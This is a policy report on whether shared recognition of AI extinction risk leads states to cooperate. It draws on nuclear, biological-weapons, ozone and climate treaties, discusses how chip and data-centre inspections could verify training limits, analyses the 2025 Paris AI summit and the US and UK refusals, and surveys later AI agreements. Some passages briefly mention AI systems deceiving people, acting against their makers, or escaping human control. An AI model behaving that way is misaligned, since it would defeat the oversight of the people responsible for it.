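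Nobody knows for certain why the Soviet Union cheated. Inspections on both sides might have prevented the programme if Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were cheating too, but could only have exposed it if they wanted the weapons regardless. Milton Leitenberg, who gave the testimony to Congress, concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials that an American disinformation campaign did not affect the decision to cheat, which is some evidence against the first explanation. But a 900-page history that he co-wrote could not settle the motive, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

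The convention still has no inspection system more than fifty years after it took effect. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, a working group on strengthening it meets in Geneva on 7–11 December 2026. Its topics include compliance and verification.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 governments agreed on a convention that set no limits on CFCs, and British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1987, 13 years after the warning, states signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments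 required a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and the parties have eliminated nearly all the chemicals the protocol controls.

Each government reports its production, imports and exports, and scientists can compare the totals with the amount of each gas in the air. This check worked in 2018, when researchers reported, without needing to search factories, that emissions of one banned gas were rising. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

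Of the four cases, ozone best supports the claim that shared recognition of a danger makes states cooperate, because governments acted on a scientific warning before the worst harm had arrived. When they signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. But conditions were unusually favourable. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The American government's estimates suggested that the country would gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone, mainly by avoiding skin cancers. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made refusing to join costly, and from 1990 richer members paid poorer ones to switch.

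### Climate change

Governments created a scientific panel on climate change in 1988, and in 1992 nearly all of them signed a convention to prevent dangerous interference with the climate. Few dangers have had such broad official recognition. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries, but the United States never ratified it, and the limits did not cover China or India. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. The United States has left that agreement twice. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1992.

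Countries have been slow to cut their use of fossil fuels because these fuels have powered most of the economy, cutting them has been expensive, and each country can free ride on the others' cuts. Poor verification explains little of the delay. Countries know roughly how much coal, oil and gas their rivals burn, because companies trade these fuels and governments keep statistics on them. Progress has been faster where substitutes have become cheap, as with solar panels and electric cars.

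The economist Scott Barrett puts ozone protection and climate change in the same category because success in both depends on the total effort of all countries, and agreements are hard to enforce (classification reproduced in Wulfsohn, 2016, *Friendly AI as a global public good*). States have largely solved the ozone problem but not climate change, so the category cannot explain the difference. The cost of giving up what causes the harm probably explains more.

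### What recognition did, and what did the rest

| Danger | Warning or recognition | What states agreed | How they could check | What else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1944–46 | No deal in 1946, a partial test ban in 1963, non-proliferation in 1968, and caps from 1972 to 2026 | Detection from outside, satellites, later inspectors | The Cuban crisis, few producers, superpower interest |
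| Biological weapons | Ban on use in 1925 | Complete ban in 1972 | No inspections | The weapons added little to American power |
| Ozone loss | 1974 | Binding cuts in 1987, then a phase-out | Trade reports and air samples | Few producers, substitutes, trade penalties |
| Climate change | 1988–92 | Binding limits for some in 1997, voluntary targets in 2015 | National reports and fuel statistics | High costs and, until recently, few cheap substitutes |

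In all four cases governments recognised the danger before they accepted limits, which fits the claim that recognition is necessary for cooperation. It is hard to imagine the Montreal Protocol without Molina and Rowland's research. Recognition also put the subject on the agenda and gave leaders a reason to resume talks after they failed, as they did over nuclear tests.

Shared recognition of a danger does not explain why some agreements succeeded and others failed. Climate change is the most widely recognized of these dangers, yet the limits on it are among the weakest. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that states can agree to a complete ban without a way to check compliance, and that such a ban may fail in the most important cases. The agreements that worked best had some way of detecting violations and required states to give up something they could do without.

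Four cases are too few to prove a rule. They are also famous ones, chosen because states at least tried to reach an agreement, so they leave out dangers that governments recognised but never negotiated about. The nuclear treaties are not independent of one another, because they mostly involved the same two governments. One clear example is enough to show that recognition can fail to produce limits, so the comparison supports that conclusion better than any claim about which other conditions are essential.

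### How AI compares

Frontier AI meets one of these conditions, a small number of producers, fairly well. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train the most capable models, and they depend on advanced chips that even fewer companies can make. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most frontier development. This concentration may not last, because China is building its own chip industry and the cost of training a model of a given ability tends to fall.

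Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other gases and go on making refrigerators, but nothing else offers the economic and military benefits of a more capable AI model. The nearest equivalent to a substitute would be Russell's proposed machines that defer to people, if engineers could make them work. Safety research could therefore make an agreement much easier for states to accept, by producing a safe design that others could copy. Wulfsohn classes such research among the goods that a single country can supply for everyone, as one country could deflect an asteroid.

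No AI disaster or near-disaster has occurred on the scale of Hiroshima or the Cuban crisis. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the risk of an AI accident is subtler and more dependent on theory than the danger of a bomb. They add that governments may have to decide how to control future technologies before those technologies cause visible harm. A frightening but limited accident could change this, but it might equally lead each government to strengthen its own programme.

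The most disputed condition is the leading power's interest in limits. A country with a few hundred well-hidden nuclear missiles gains little from thousands more, which made it easier for the superpowers to reduce their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more AI capability stops being useful. In a model by Roussel and colleagues, however, a state with a modest lead would gain from a mutual pause, as long as the pause preserved its lead.

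AI's civilian and military uses are also hard to separate. An inspector inside a uranium enrichment plant can tell whether it is making reactor fuel or weapons-grade material, but the same AI model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in a power grid. Dafoe argues in *AI Governance* that arms control is especially difficult for technologies of this kind. A limit on frontier AI would restrict a large part of the economy, as limits on fossil fuels do.

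### How states could check a limit on AI

A state can count missile silos from space but not AI models, which are computer files that anyone with access can copy. Researchers have therefore concentrated on chips, which are physical objects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers three tasks: finding the chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are genuine. It uses limits on the computing power used for training as a stand-in for limits on danger, because nobody yet knows how to write a precise rule against dangerous systems.

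Training a frontier model takes so much computation that it is difficult to hide. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about 1.16 million chip-days. A data centre with 10,000 such chips could do it in 116 days, while someone with 100 chips would need almost 32 years. Inspectors could therefore ignore small users and concentrate on large data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

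Inspectors would first need a list of data centres, which they could compile from chip sales, satellite images and intelligence. At each one, they would compare the work its owner declared with the work its chips could have done, estimated from electricity use. They might also rerun a sample of the declared training to see whether it produced the same result. If the declared work explained all the computing, the chips would have had no capacity left for a secret training run.

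The amount of computing that inspectors can miss depends on the total number of chips. If they can account for 95% of the computing in a data centre with 10,000 chips, the remaining 5% equals 500 chips, which would need more than six years to reach the threshold. In a country with a million chips, the same 5% equals 50,000 chips, which would reach the threshold in 23 days if the country could link them together. Inspections must therefore become more accurate as countries build more data centres, or the threshold must rise.

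Limits on training do not settle whether a finished model is safe enough to release. Governments could agree on tests and forbid the release of a model that failed them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the company had tested the model it was actually using, not a less dangerous version. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checking compliance is separate from choosing a good rule. A model could still be dangerous even if inspectors established beyond doubt that it scored below a limit on some test.

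### What is ready

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at RAND, drew on 18 interviews with experts to compare six ways of checking large-scale AI work:

| Method | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips record what they have run | Some versions are common, but determined states could probably defeat them, and insecure chips may need replacing |
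| Taps on data-centre networks | Devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could fit them to existing chips, but much of the technology does not exist yet |
| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether the declared work explains the chips' activity | Unsolved technical problems remain, and both sides need a small computing centre they can trust |
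| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations and receive protection | Ready to set up |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Simple, and states have used them before |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on one another | Already in use, though hard for third parties to confirm |

The verification methods that are ready depend on people, and it is unclear how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. This fits the history of biological weapons, where defectors exposed the Soviet programme only after many years. Technical methods could provide much stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect states could evade them until engineers make substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every obstacle they identified, and recommend funding, pilot projects and attempts by friendly experts to defeat the equipment.

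How reliable inspections must be depends on how confident a government needs to be that its rival is complying. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to comply or to cheat, and that inspections catch a cheat with probability d and never accuse an honest state. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that the rival is complying rises from one-half to 1/(2 − d). A government that needs to be two-thirds confident, as in the race with risks of 40% and 50%, could hold back if d were above 50%. The leader who dreaded defeat more than extinction needed about 92% confidence, so d would have to be about 91%.

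Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three methods that depend on people had a 30% chance of catching a cheat. If they worked independently, together they would catch one 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time, roughly enough for the government that needs two-thirds confidence. All six methods at 30% each would reach 88%, which is still too low for the more fearful leader. The methods may not be independent, though, because a state that can frighten its engineers into silence may defeat both whistleblowers and interviews. Detection must also come early enough for the other side to respond. Imperfect checks can still make restraint reasonable, but the more a government fears losing, the better they have to be.

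The trade-off that sank the Baruch Plan could be worse for AI. Inspectors who learned the location of a Soviet uranium plant could not take the plant, but someone with access to a data centre might copy the model itself. Baker and colleagues propose equipment that would confirm compliance without revealing code, data or models, though both sides would have to trust whoever built it. They also warn that monitoring could concentrate information and power, especially if the equipment could shut chips down, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

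Political conditions may be as large an obstacle as engineering. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's nuclear sites in the near future, and suggests that states cooperate on satellite monitoring instead. Satellites can help find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing. The test-ban negotiators dealt with the same distrust by banning only the tests they could detect from outside. For AI, this might mean limiting the construction of the largest data centres. That would be a cruder rule than a limit on dangerous models, but states could begin to check compliance sooner.

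*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that no agreement would be needed if the United States kept its lead through export controls on chips and very strong protection of its models. The United States would then not have to assure a rival, but everyone's safety would depend on it keeping control of its own systems, and China would have little reason to share information about the dangers it discovers.

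## What Paris agreed, and why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

On 11 February 2025 the leaders in Paris only had to decide whether to sign a six-paragraph statement that placed no limits on anyone. The French agenda included no proposal to inspect data centres or cap training runs. Whether the American and British refusals count against the claim that shared recognition of extinction risk makes states cooperate therefore depends on what the statement contained and why the two governments refused to sign it.

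### The French agenda

Five groups, one for each theme, prepared the summit, and more than 700 people took part in their meetings. In the French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, President Emmanuel Macron listed trusted AI systems, benefits shared on a vast scale, independent access to AI, and effective international governance as the priorities. The organisers asked everyone attending, "How can we massively develop artificial intelligence technologies and uses across all world countries?"

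The group on trusted AI, which brought together more than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations and about 30 companies, was responsible for safety. Its planned work covered cybersecurity, disinformation, discrimination and "the serious risks that could result from malicious use". The group also planned to review the safety promises that leading AI companies had already made. The French agenda therefore included misuse, one of the two dangers that worried governments at Bletchley. Loss of control, the other danger and the one researchers link most directly to extinction, does not appear in the description of the group's work.

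French officials had at least heard the argument about extinction. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records a hearing on the summit that its foreign affairs committee held six days before the leaders met. Julien Nocetti, a digital adviser at the foreign ministry who was speaking for himself, told the deputies that the world was divided between techno-optimists and alarmists who stress potentially existential risks. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, was more interested in making the subject concrete. She said the summit had a clear economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and that the more people understand and try AI, the more they see it as a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks rather than as science fiction.

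Macron pursued the economic aim on the first evening. In his speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment, much of it for data centres. He said France had 35 sites ready and got more than three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. He promised to simplify regulations and to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame after its fire. He told the investors, "We are back in the race now," and near the end of the speech he said, "Let's rush."

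Much of the money was foreign. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the United Arab Emirates was to provide €30 billion to €50 billion and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield another €20 billion, together 46% to 64% of the total. Macron compared the sum with Stargate, the American data-centre project announced in January at up to $500 billion, and called it "the same ratio". By population he was about right, since the French total was a little over a fifth of Stargate's and France has about a fifth as many people as the United States. Both figures were promises of future spending.

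The next day he drew three messages from the summit, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *REPLAY*. The first was that it was time for innovation and rapid acceleration, and the other two were trust and international governance. Ursula von der Leyen, who had read the scientists' sentence about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023, was also optimistic. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that she described leadership in AI as still "up for grabs" and announced €50 billion of European money on top of €150 billion that companies had pledged. Her Paris speech does not contradict the earlier one, because she had never said that she believed the scientists' warning. But it does show that a leader can quote the warning and still use a world summit to talk about catching up.

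France was poorly placed to act as a neutral broker because it wanted to narrow the gap with the United States and China and had a promising AI company, Mistral. While he chaired the talks, Macron was also recruiting investors for another competitor in the AI race. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra competitors usually make disaster more likely.

### The statement

The text bears the title *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its signatories affirmed six priorities, and most of them came with some follow-up:

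| Priority | What the signatories announced or promised |
|---|---|
| Wider access to AI, to narrow digital divides | A platform and incubator for public interest AI, with nine founding countries |
| AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy | Continued work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information |
| Innovation without concentrated markets | Nothing specific |
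| Good effects on jobs and growth | A network of observatories to study AI's effect on work |
| AI that is sustainable for people and the planet | An observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency |
| Better-coordinated international governance | A renewed commitment to a UN dialogue on AI and a UN scientific panel |

None of this restricts what a state or a company may build. The platform was the most substantial item. The chair of the French parliamentary hearing said the planned budget of the foundation for public interest AI was €2.5 billion over five years. That is about 2% of the investment Macron had announced.

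Safety comes up mainly in the fifth paragraph. The signatories wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The word "risks" appears once, in the promise about information integrity, which concerns false and manipulated content. The words "extinction", "catastrophic", "misuse" and "frontier" do not appear, nor does any reference to losing control of AI. Many of the same governments had warned of possible catastrophic harm fifteen months earlier.

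The statement also contains no thresholds for severe risk, although the ministers at Seoul had aimed to have proposals on these ready for the French summit. This was the most concrete follow-up scheduled. Some companies did better than the governments. CSIS found that many of the firms that had made safety commitments at Seoul had complied with them, but none of those firms presented its safety framework in Paris, and they used the stage to launch products instead.

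One passage may even make later limits harder. The signatories wrote that their actions focused on "open AI models", subject to each country's own rules. Anybody can download and run an open model, which helps poorer countries and smaller firms that would otherwise depend on a few American companies. But a government cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and a user can strip out its safeguards, which is the problem Russell had little hope of solving.

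Negotiators had almost finished the text before the leaders arrived. According to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), all the EU's member states had approved it by the evening of 6 February. The draft in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated 7 February, is nearly identical to the final version, which the French president's office released under the same title (Élysée, 2025). The main difference is in the paragraph on governance. In the draft, the signatories say they have "worked towards a mapping" of existing rules and institutions, but in the final version they only take note of discussions elsewhere. Nobody has explained the change publicly, but it made the text a little vaguer on one of the points that Britain would complain about.

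Counts of the signatories differ. On 11 February, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list that day also numbered 58 countries, but it included Estonia twice and omitted Cambodia. The copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website includes Cambodia and lists 58 different countries and the same two unions. Later, Climate Action counted 61 countries plus the two unions, while CSIS's total of 61 includes regional blocs.

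China signed the Paris statement. Zhang Guoqing, the vice premier who represented it, offered to work with other nations on AI security, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. China would have found little to object to in the text, in which the signatories promised to help developing countries, favoured open models and left the main work on governance to the United Nations. It had also accepted general wording at Bletchley and stayed out of the more specific ministers' statement at Seoul. China's signature and the American refusal are therefore both poor evidence of whether those governments feared extinction.

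The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, noted in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that several governments from the Bletchley process besides the United States and the United Kingdom also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey joined the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Canadian list. Some may be missing only because they had nobody there to approve the text.

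### What Vance said

JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, began by saying he was there to talk about AI opportunity and not about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He then said that the United States would keep its lead and be the partner other countries chose, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the administration would make sure AI created jobs for American workers.

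Vance mentioned safety several more times, always as something to weigh against progress or to be suspicious of. He said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He warned that large companies often ask for safety rules that protect them from smaller rivals, and said governments should ask whom such rules benefit. He promised to keep American AI and chips away from adversaries who would use them to threaten others. Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

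Vance did not deny that AI could cause human extinction. The transcript of his speech contains nothing about extinction, catastrophe or loss of control, and his remark that AI "will never replace human beings" was about jobs, not extinction. He did openly rank safety in general below opportunity. A leader could have given this speech while privately putting the risk of extinction at one in ten, or without ever having thought about it.

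Vance came closest to the subject in a story about a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said weapons like it do harm in the wrong hands but serve "liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. He then compared AI with these weapons, as another thing people might consider dangerous, and warned that holding back would endanger the whole project the American founders had begun.

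Vance's comparison of AI to a sabre covers misuse but not a system that acts against its owner, because a sabre does nothing unless somebody wields it. If a government thinks of AI this way, its best protection is to have the most powerful AI, and learning that AI is more dangerous gives it a stronger reason to race. This closing anecdote is weak evidence of Vance's views, though, because he may simply have liked the story, and speeches to foreign leaders are a poor guide to private beliefs.

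Vance's warning about large companies matters more for the recognition claim. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the best-known statement on extinction, which was persuasive partly because the people building the technology were alarmed by it. By Vance's reasoning, their alarm is a reason for suspicion, because costly rules would hurt their smaller competitors more. He has a point, since companies do lobby for rules that suit them. But university scientists with nothing to sell also signed, and the suspicion does not apply to their arguments. Still, further warnings from inside the industry may do little to persuade an administration that thinks this way.

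Free-market advocates welcomed the speech. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute praised it for rejecting the precautionary principle, under which regulators restrict a technology until its makers show it is safe. The principle is close to a suggestion the British chair recorded at Bletchley, where participants discussed presuming some models dangerous until proved otherwise.

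### The case for changing the subject

Supporters of the new theme had three main arguments, the simplest of which was growth. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told the summit that the biggest risk was "missing out" and predicted a golden age of innovation, according to the IEEE Computer Society. European governments had reason to worry about missing out, because their economies had been growing slowly. Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit* describes the pressure on the EU to loosen its rules after Donald Trump scrapped his predecessor's.

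The second argument was about access. The French Presidency counted only seven countries that took part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 that took part in none. Those 119 governments had no say over a technology that would change their economies, and a discussion confined to the dangers of the most advanced models had little to offer them. Wider access could also help a global limit work, because a government that expects a share of AI's benefits has more reason to accept restrictions on it. The Montreal Protocol spread partly because richer members paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. But most of the 119 countries have no frontier AI companies to restrain. An agreement to reduce extinction risk needs the United States and China first, and inviting more than 100 countries made it harder to find wording that everyone would accept.

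The third argument was that Bletchley had given too much attention to a speculative danger. eTrade for all, a website on digital trade and development, defended the summit while acknowledging that the statement was modest and lacked two key signatures. It called the summit a success because it had moved the debate away from Bletchley's focus on risk and towards innovation and the public good. Disagreement among the experts behind the International AI Safety Report gave this view some support. But the same disagreement is also a reason not to leave the subject out, since a danger can justify precautions even when people don't expect it to occur.

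These are reasonable grounds for a summit on other subjects, but they do not explain why the follow-up to Seoul lapsed. Governments could have discussed growth in the main hall and published proposals on severe risk the same week. Safety researchers did meet at side events around the city, but mostly apart from the officials who could act on their concerns. CSIS reports that some of these events concentrated on loss of human control, and that Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the International AI Safety Report, seemed to be at all of them.

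### The critics

Some critics of the statement had concerns other than extinction. David Leslie, who directs ethics research at the Alan Turing Institute in London, complained to a journalist that it did too little about real harms that were already obvious (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). He also wanted more discussion of fair access to computing power for smaller countries. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, said that when so many countries draft together, they tend to settle on the smallest common denominator, and that on fundamental rights the signatories had "just committed to talking more".

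Max Tegmark called the Paris statement a step backwards and said its weakness had led countries not to sign. His organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had urged governments to refuse because it considered the text vague and unambitious. Refusing to sign therefore does not necessarily show indifference to the danger, since one of the groups most worried about extinction recommended it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published. He predicted that AI systems would have the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to discuss how to ensure that democracies lead in AI, including by controlling the supply of chips, so that authoritarian states cannot use AI to dominate the world militarily. He also wanted it to address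 job disruption and security risks, from terrorists with biological weapons to AI systems that act against their makers.

Amodei had signed the 2023 statement on extinction and runs a company that studies how AI systems deceive people, so few executives can have thought harder about the danger. His first request was still that his own side stay ahead. On security, he asked governments to make companies disclose their safety plans and to measure dangerous abilities with outside testers. These steps would be useful and could prepare the way for a limit, but neither is one. His statement illustrates how a person can accept the danger and still prefer a race won by the right side to no race at all. He might answer that he would prefer mutual restraint if he thought it possible, and the statement does not show whether that is true.

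### Why Britain refused

On the day Britain declined to sign, a government spokesperson told the BBC that it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, a minister gave almost the same answer to a member of the House of Lords. The letter from Twycross (2025) added that Britain had signed agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, and that it wanted any law of its own to fit within a broader global approach to AI security.

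The reason fits the text fairly well. In the paragraph on governance, the signatories mostly underline, recognise or take note of things, and the words "national security" do not appear. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which the French drafters described as the approach of the earlier summits. This limit rules out discussing military uses, but the drafters could still have discussed terrorists using chatbots, since Bletchley and Seoul had both covered misuse.

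Some observers were not convinced. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, found it difficult to say exactly what the government disagreed with. His difficulty is understandable, because a weak statement is usually easier to sign than a strong one, and Britain could have signed and then complained that the text did not go far enough. By refusing, it lost some goodwill in Paris and did not change the wording.

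Another possible explanation is that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. Its refusal became public on the same day as the American one, soon after Vance had spoken. Asked about this, the prime minister's spokesperson said that officials were "not aware of the US reasons or position" and that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) put it slightly differently, reporting that the text failed to reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security". The mention of "opportunity" fits less well with the idea that Britain simply wanted more about danger.

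According to PYMNTS, a British government source also told reporters that Britain had been unable to amend specific language in the declaration. The source did not say which language. If the source is right, Britain tried to negotiate before it refused, which suggests that it had its own objection and makes a last-minute decision to follow Vance less likely. Britain could still have had both motives, objecting to the text and also finding it convenient to side with the United States.

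RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* read the refusal more generously, suggesting that it could signal a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That change partly supports the official explanation, since it shows the government was thinking about AI in terms of security. But "security" suggests attackers, such as hackers and hostile states, and the government's explanations did not mention loss of control or extinction. Britain may have wanted a text that dealt more seriously with danger, but there is no evidence that it had extinction risk in mind.

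### Why the United States refused

The United States gave no reason for not signing. The Irish Examiner reported that it did not immediately explain its decision, and the Law Gazette, a magazine for British solicitors, wrote that it had "declined to set out its reasons". Vance did not mention the statement in his speech. All other accounts of the US reasons are second-hand or inferred, and they vary in quality.

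The most specific evidence comes from accounts of the negotiations, including a report in The Times, reposted by Storyfa, that the United States had pushed to remove the wording about inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI and about taking international frameworks into account. CSIS also heard that the American side disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, and the emphasis on working through multilateral bodies. Both accounts fit the policies of an administration that was dismantling diversity programmes and withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. The statement cites the climate-themed Paris Pact for People and the Planet in its first paragraph. A source close to the organisers told PYMNTS more generally that nobody had expected the United States to sign, given its resistance to strict regulation.

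The remaining explanations are inferences. RUSI reported that the language on diversity and inclusion was "widely speculated" to be part of the motive. Worldcrunch, which publishes translated journalism, observed that the statement was the first international document drafted since Trump's return to office, and read the refusal as a sign that the United States would go its own way. Vance's speech makes dislike of regulation a plausible motive, although the statement would not have regulated anything. If that was the reason, the administration was objecting to where such documents lead rather than to any duty in this one.

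None of these accounts mentions extinction or catastrophic harm, which is unsurprising because the text mentions neither. The Times and CSIS accounts are consistent with each other, and the best guess is probably that the United States did not sign because it objected to the wording on inclusion and the environment. But both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and no American official appears to have confirmed them at the time.

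Tegmark's view that a weak text drove countries away therefore explains at most one of the two refusals. Britain said it wanted more substance, while the available evidence suggests that the United States wanted less text. A version with thresholds for severe risk might have been even less welcome to the United States, so a draft that satisfied Britain could easily have met stronger American opposition.

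### What a refusal to sign can test

Paris is a poor test of American views because the administration was so new. It had been in office for three weeks when Vance spoke, and for only 17 days when the EU's governments approved the text. It had rescinded several of its predecessor's safety measures, but Vance said it was still developing its AI action plan. The refusal reflected the government's initial reaction, and American positions had changed by the time of the talks with China in 2026.

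Rivalry had also sharpened just before the summit. In January, DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that seemed to match leading American ones at a much lower cost, though a Google executive told the French deputies that the published cost was probably too low. The committee's chair presented the release as China's quick reply to Stargate. Restraint looks riskier when a rival is suddenly close behind, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead pushes the leader to cut safety. Bouverot concluded instead that open models let newcomers enter the field more cheaply. Both conclusions gave governments a reason to speed up, so the summit cannot show how the same leaders would have behaved in a calmer month.

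The most serious weakness of the summit as a test is that France chose the subject. No one asked the leaders whether they would accept a limit on frontier development if others did. A refusal to sign the statement is more relevant to some of the four premises of the recognition claim than to others.

- **Leaders accept the risk, and know that others do.** The refusal itself tells us almost nothing about belief, because a government could turn down this text whether it feared extinction or scoffed at it. It does bear slightly on what rivals knew. The United States and China had shared a form of words about catastrophic harm since Bletchley, and after Vance's speech a Chinese official had less reason to think that Washington still meant it.
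- **A state that accepts the risk prefers mutual restraint.** The statement offered no restraint to prefer. Vance's promise to keep America ahead is better evidence of what his government wanted, but he gave no sign of accepting the risk, and the premise is only about states that do.
- **States can assure each other.** The signatories promised nothing that an inspector could check, so Paris has no bearing on this.
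- **Assured states agree on limits, and the limits hold.** There were no limits to hold. The lapse of the Seoul ministers' plan is a small warning, since it shows how easily joint work can stop when some of the governments behind it change.

The summit should barely move anyone who was undecided about the strongest version of the claim, that shared recognition is enough to produce limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Paris had a 95% chance of ending without limits if that version is true, because the leaders did not share the recognition anyway, and a 99% chance if it is false. Someone who began 50% confident in that version should then drop to about 49%.

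The modest version, that recognition raises the odds of cooperation, faces a slightly harder test, because governments had partly recognised catastrophic risks and had planned the work on thresholds. Suppose the chance that they would deliver that work was 40% if the modest version is true and 20% if it is false. The absence of thresholds from the statement then lowers an undecided reader's confidence in the modest version from 50% to about 43%. That is a real drop, though a defender could reasonably call it too large. Judging by public statements, American recognition fell with the change of president, and cooperation fell with it, as the modest version predicts. But an administration hostile to regulation and international agreements would have produced both changes even if recognition had no effect on cooperation.

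Britain's government had also changed since Bletchley, but it said it was as concerned about AI's security risks as its predecessor had been, and it rejected the joint statement because the text contained too little about them. A country can evidently take some of the dangers seriously and still leave a summit with less agreement than it had fifteen months earlier, because the proposed agreement was mainly about other subjects.

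## Whether any agreement limits frontier AI development

Nothing agreed in Paris restricted anyone, but governments and companies have made several other agreements about AI. These are relevant to the fourth premise of the recognition claim, which is that states able to assure each other of restraint will agree on limits and that those limits will hold. The table compares the agreements, as they stood in December 2026, on four questions.

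| Agreement | Does it bind states? | Does it restrict training or release? | Does anyone check? | Are the United States and China in it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | No, only companies made promises | On paper, at thresholds each company sets | Rarely | Companies from both |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Not yet in force | Not directly | Parties would report to one another | The United States signed but has not ratified, China has not signed |
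| EU AI Act (2024) and its code of practice (2025) | Yes, the EU's members | Release in Europe, under conditions | Yes, the European Commission, with fines | Neither, though their companies must comply to sell there |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | No | No | No | Both |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2026) | No | No | No | Open to both |
| Manchester Compact (proposed for 2027) | Undecided | Not in the aims published so far | Independent experts would check developers | Both belong to the G20 |

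None of these binds both the United States and China and restricts what their companies may build. The Seoul commitments cover development and include companies from both countries, but they are voluntary. European law carries penalties, but neither country is subject to it.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it measured the risks of its most capable models and when it would consider a risk intolerable. In the most extreme case, the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

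That was a stricter promise than any government had made, but each company would set its own limit. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

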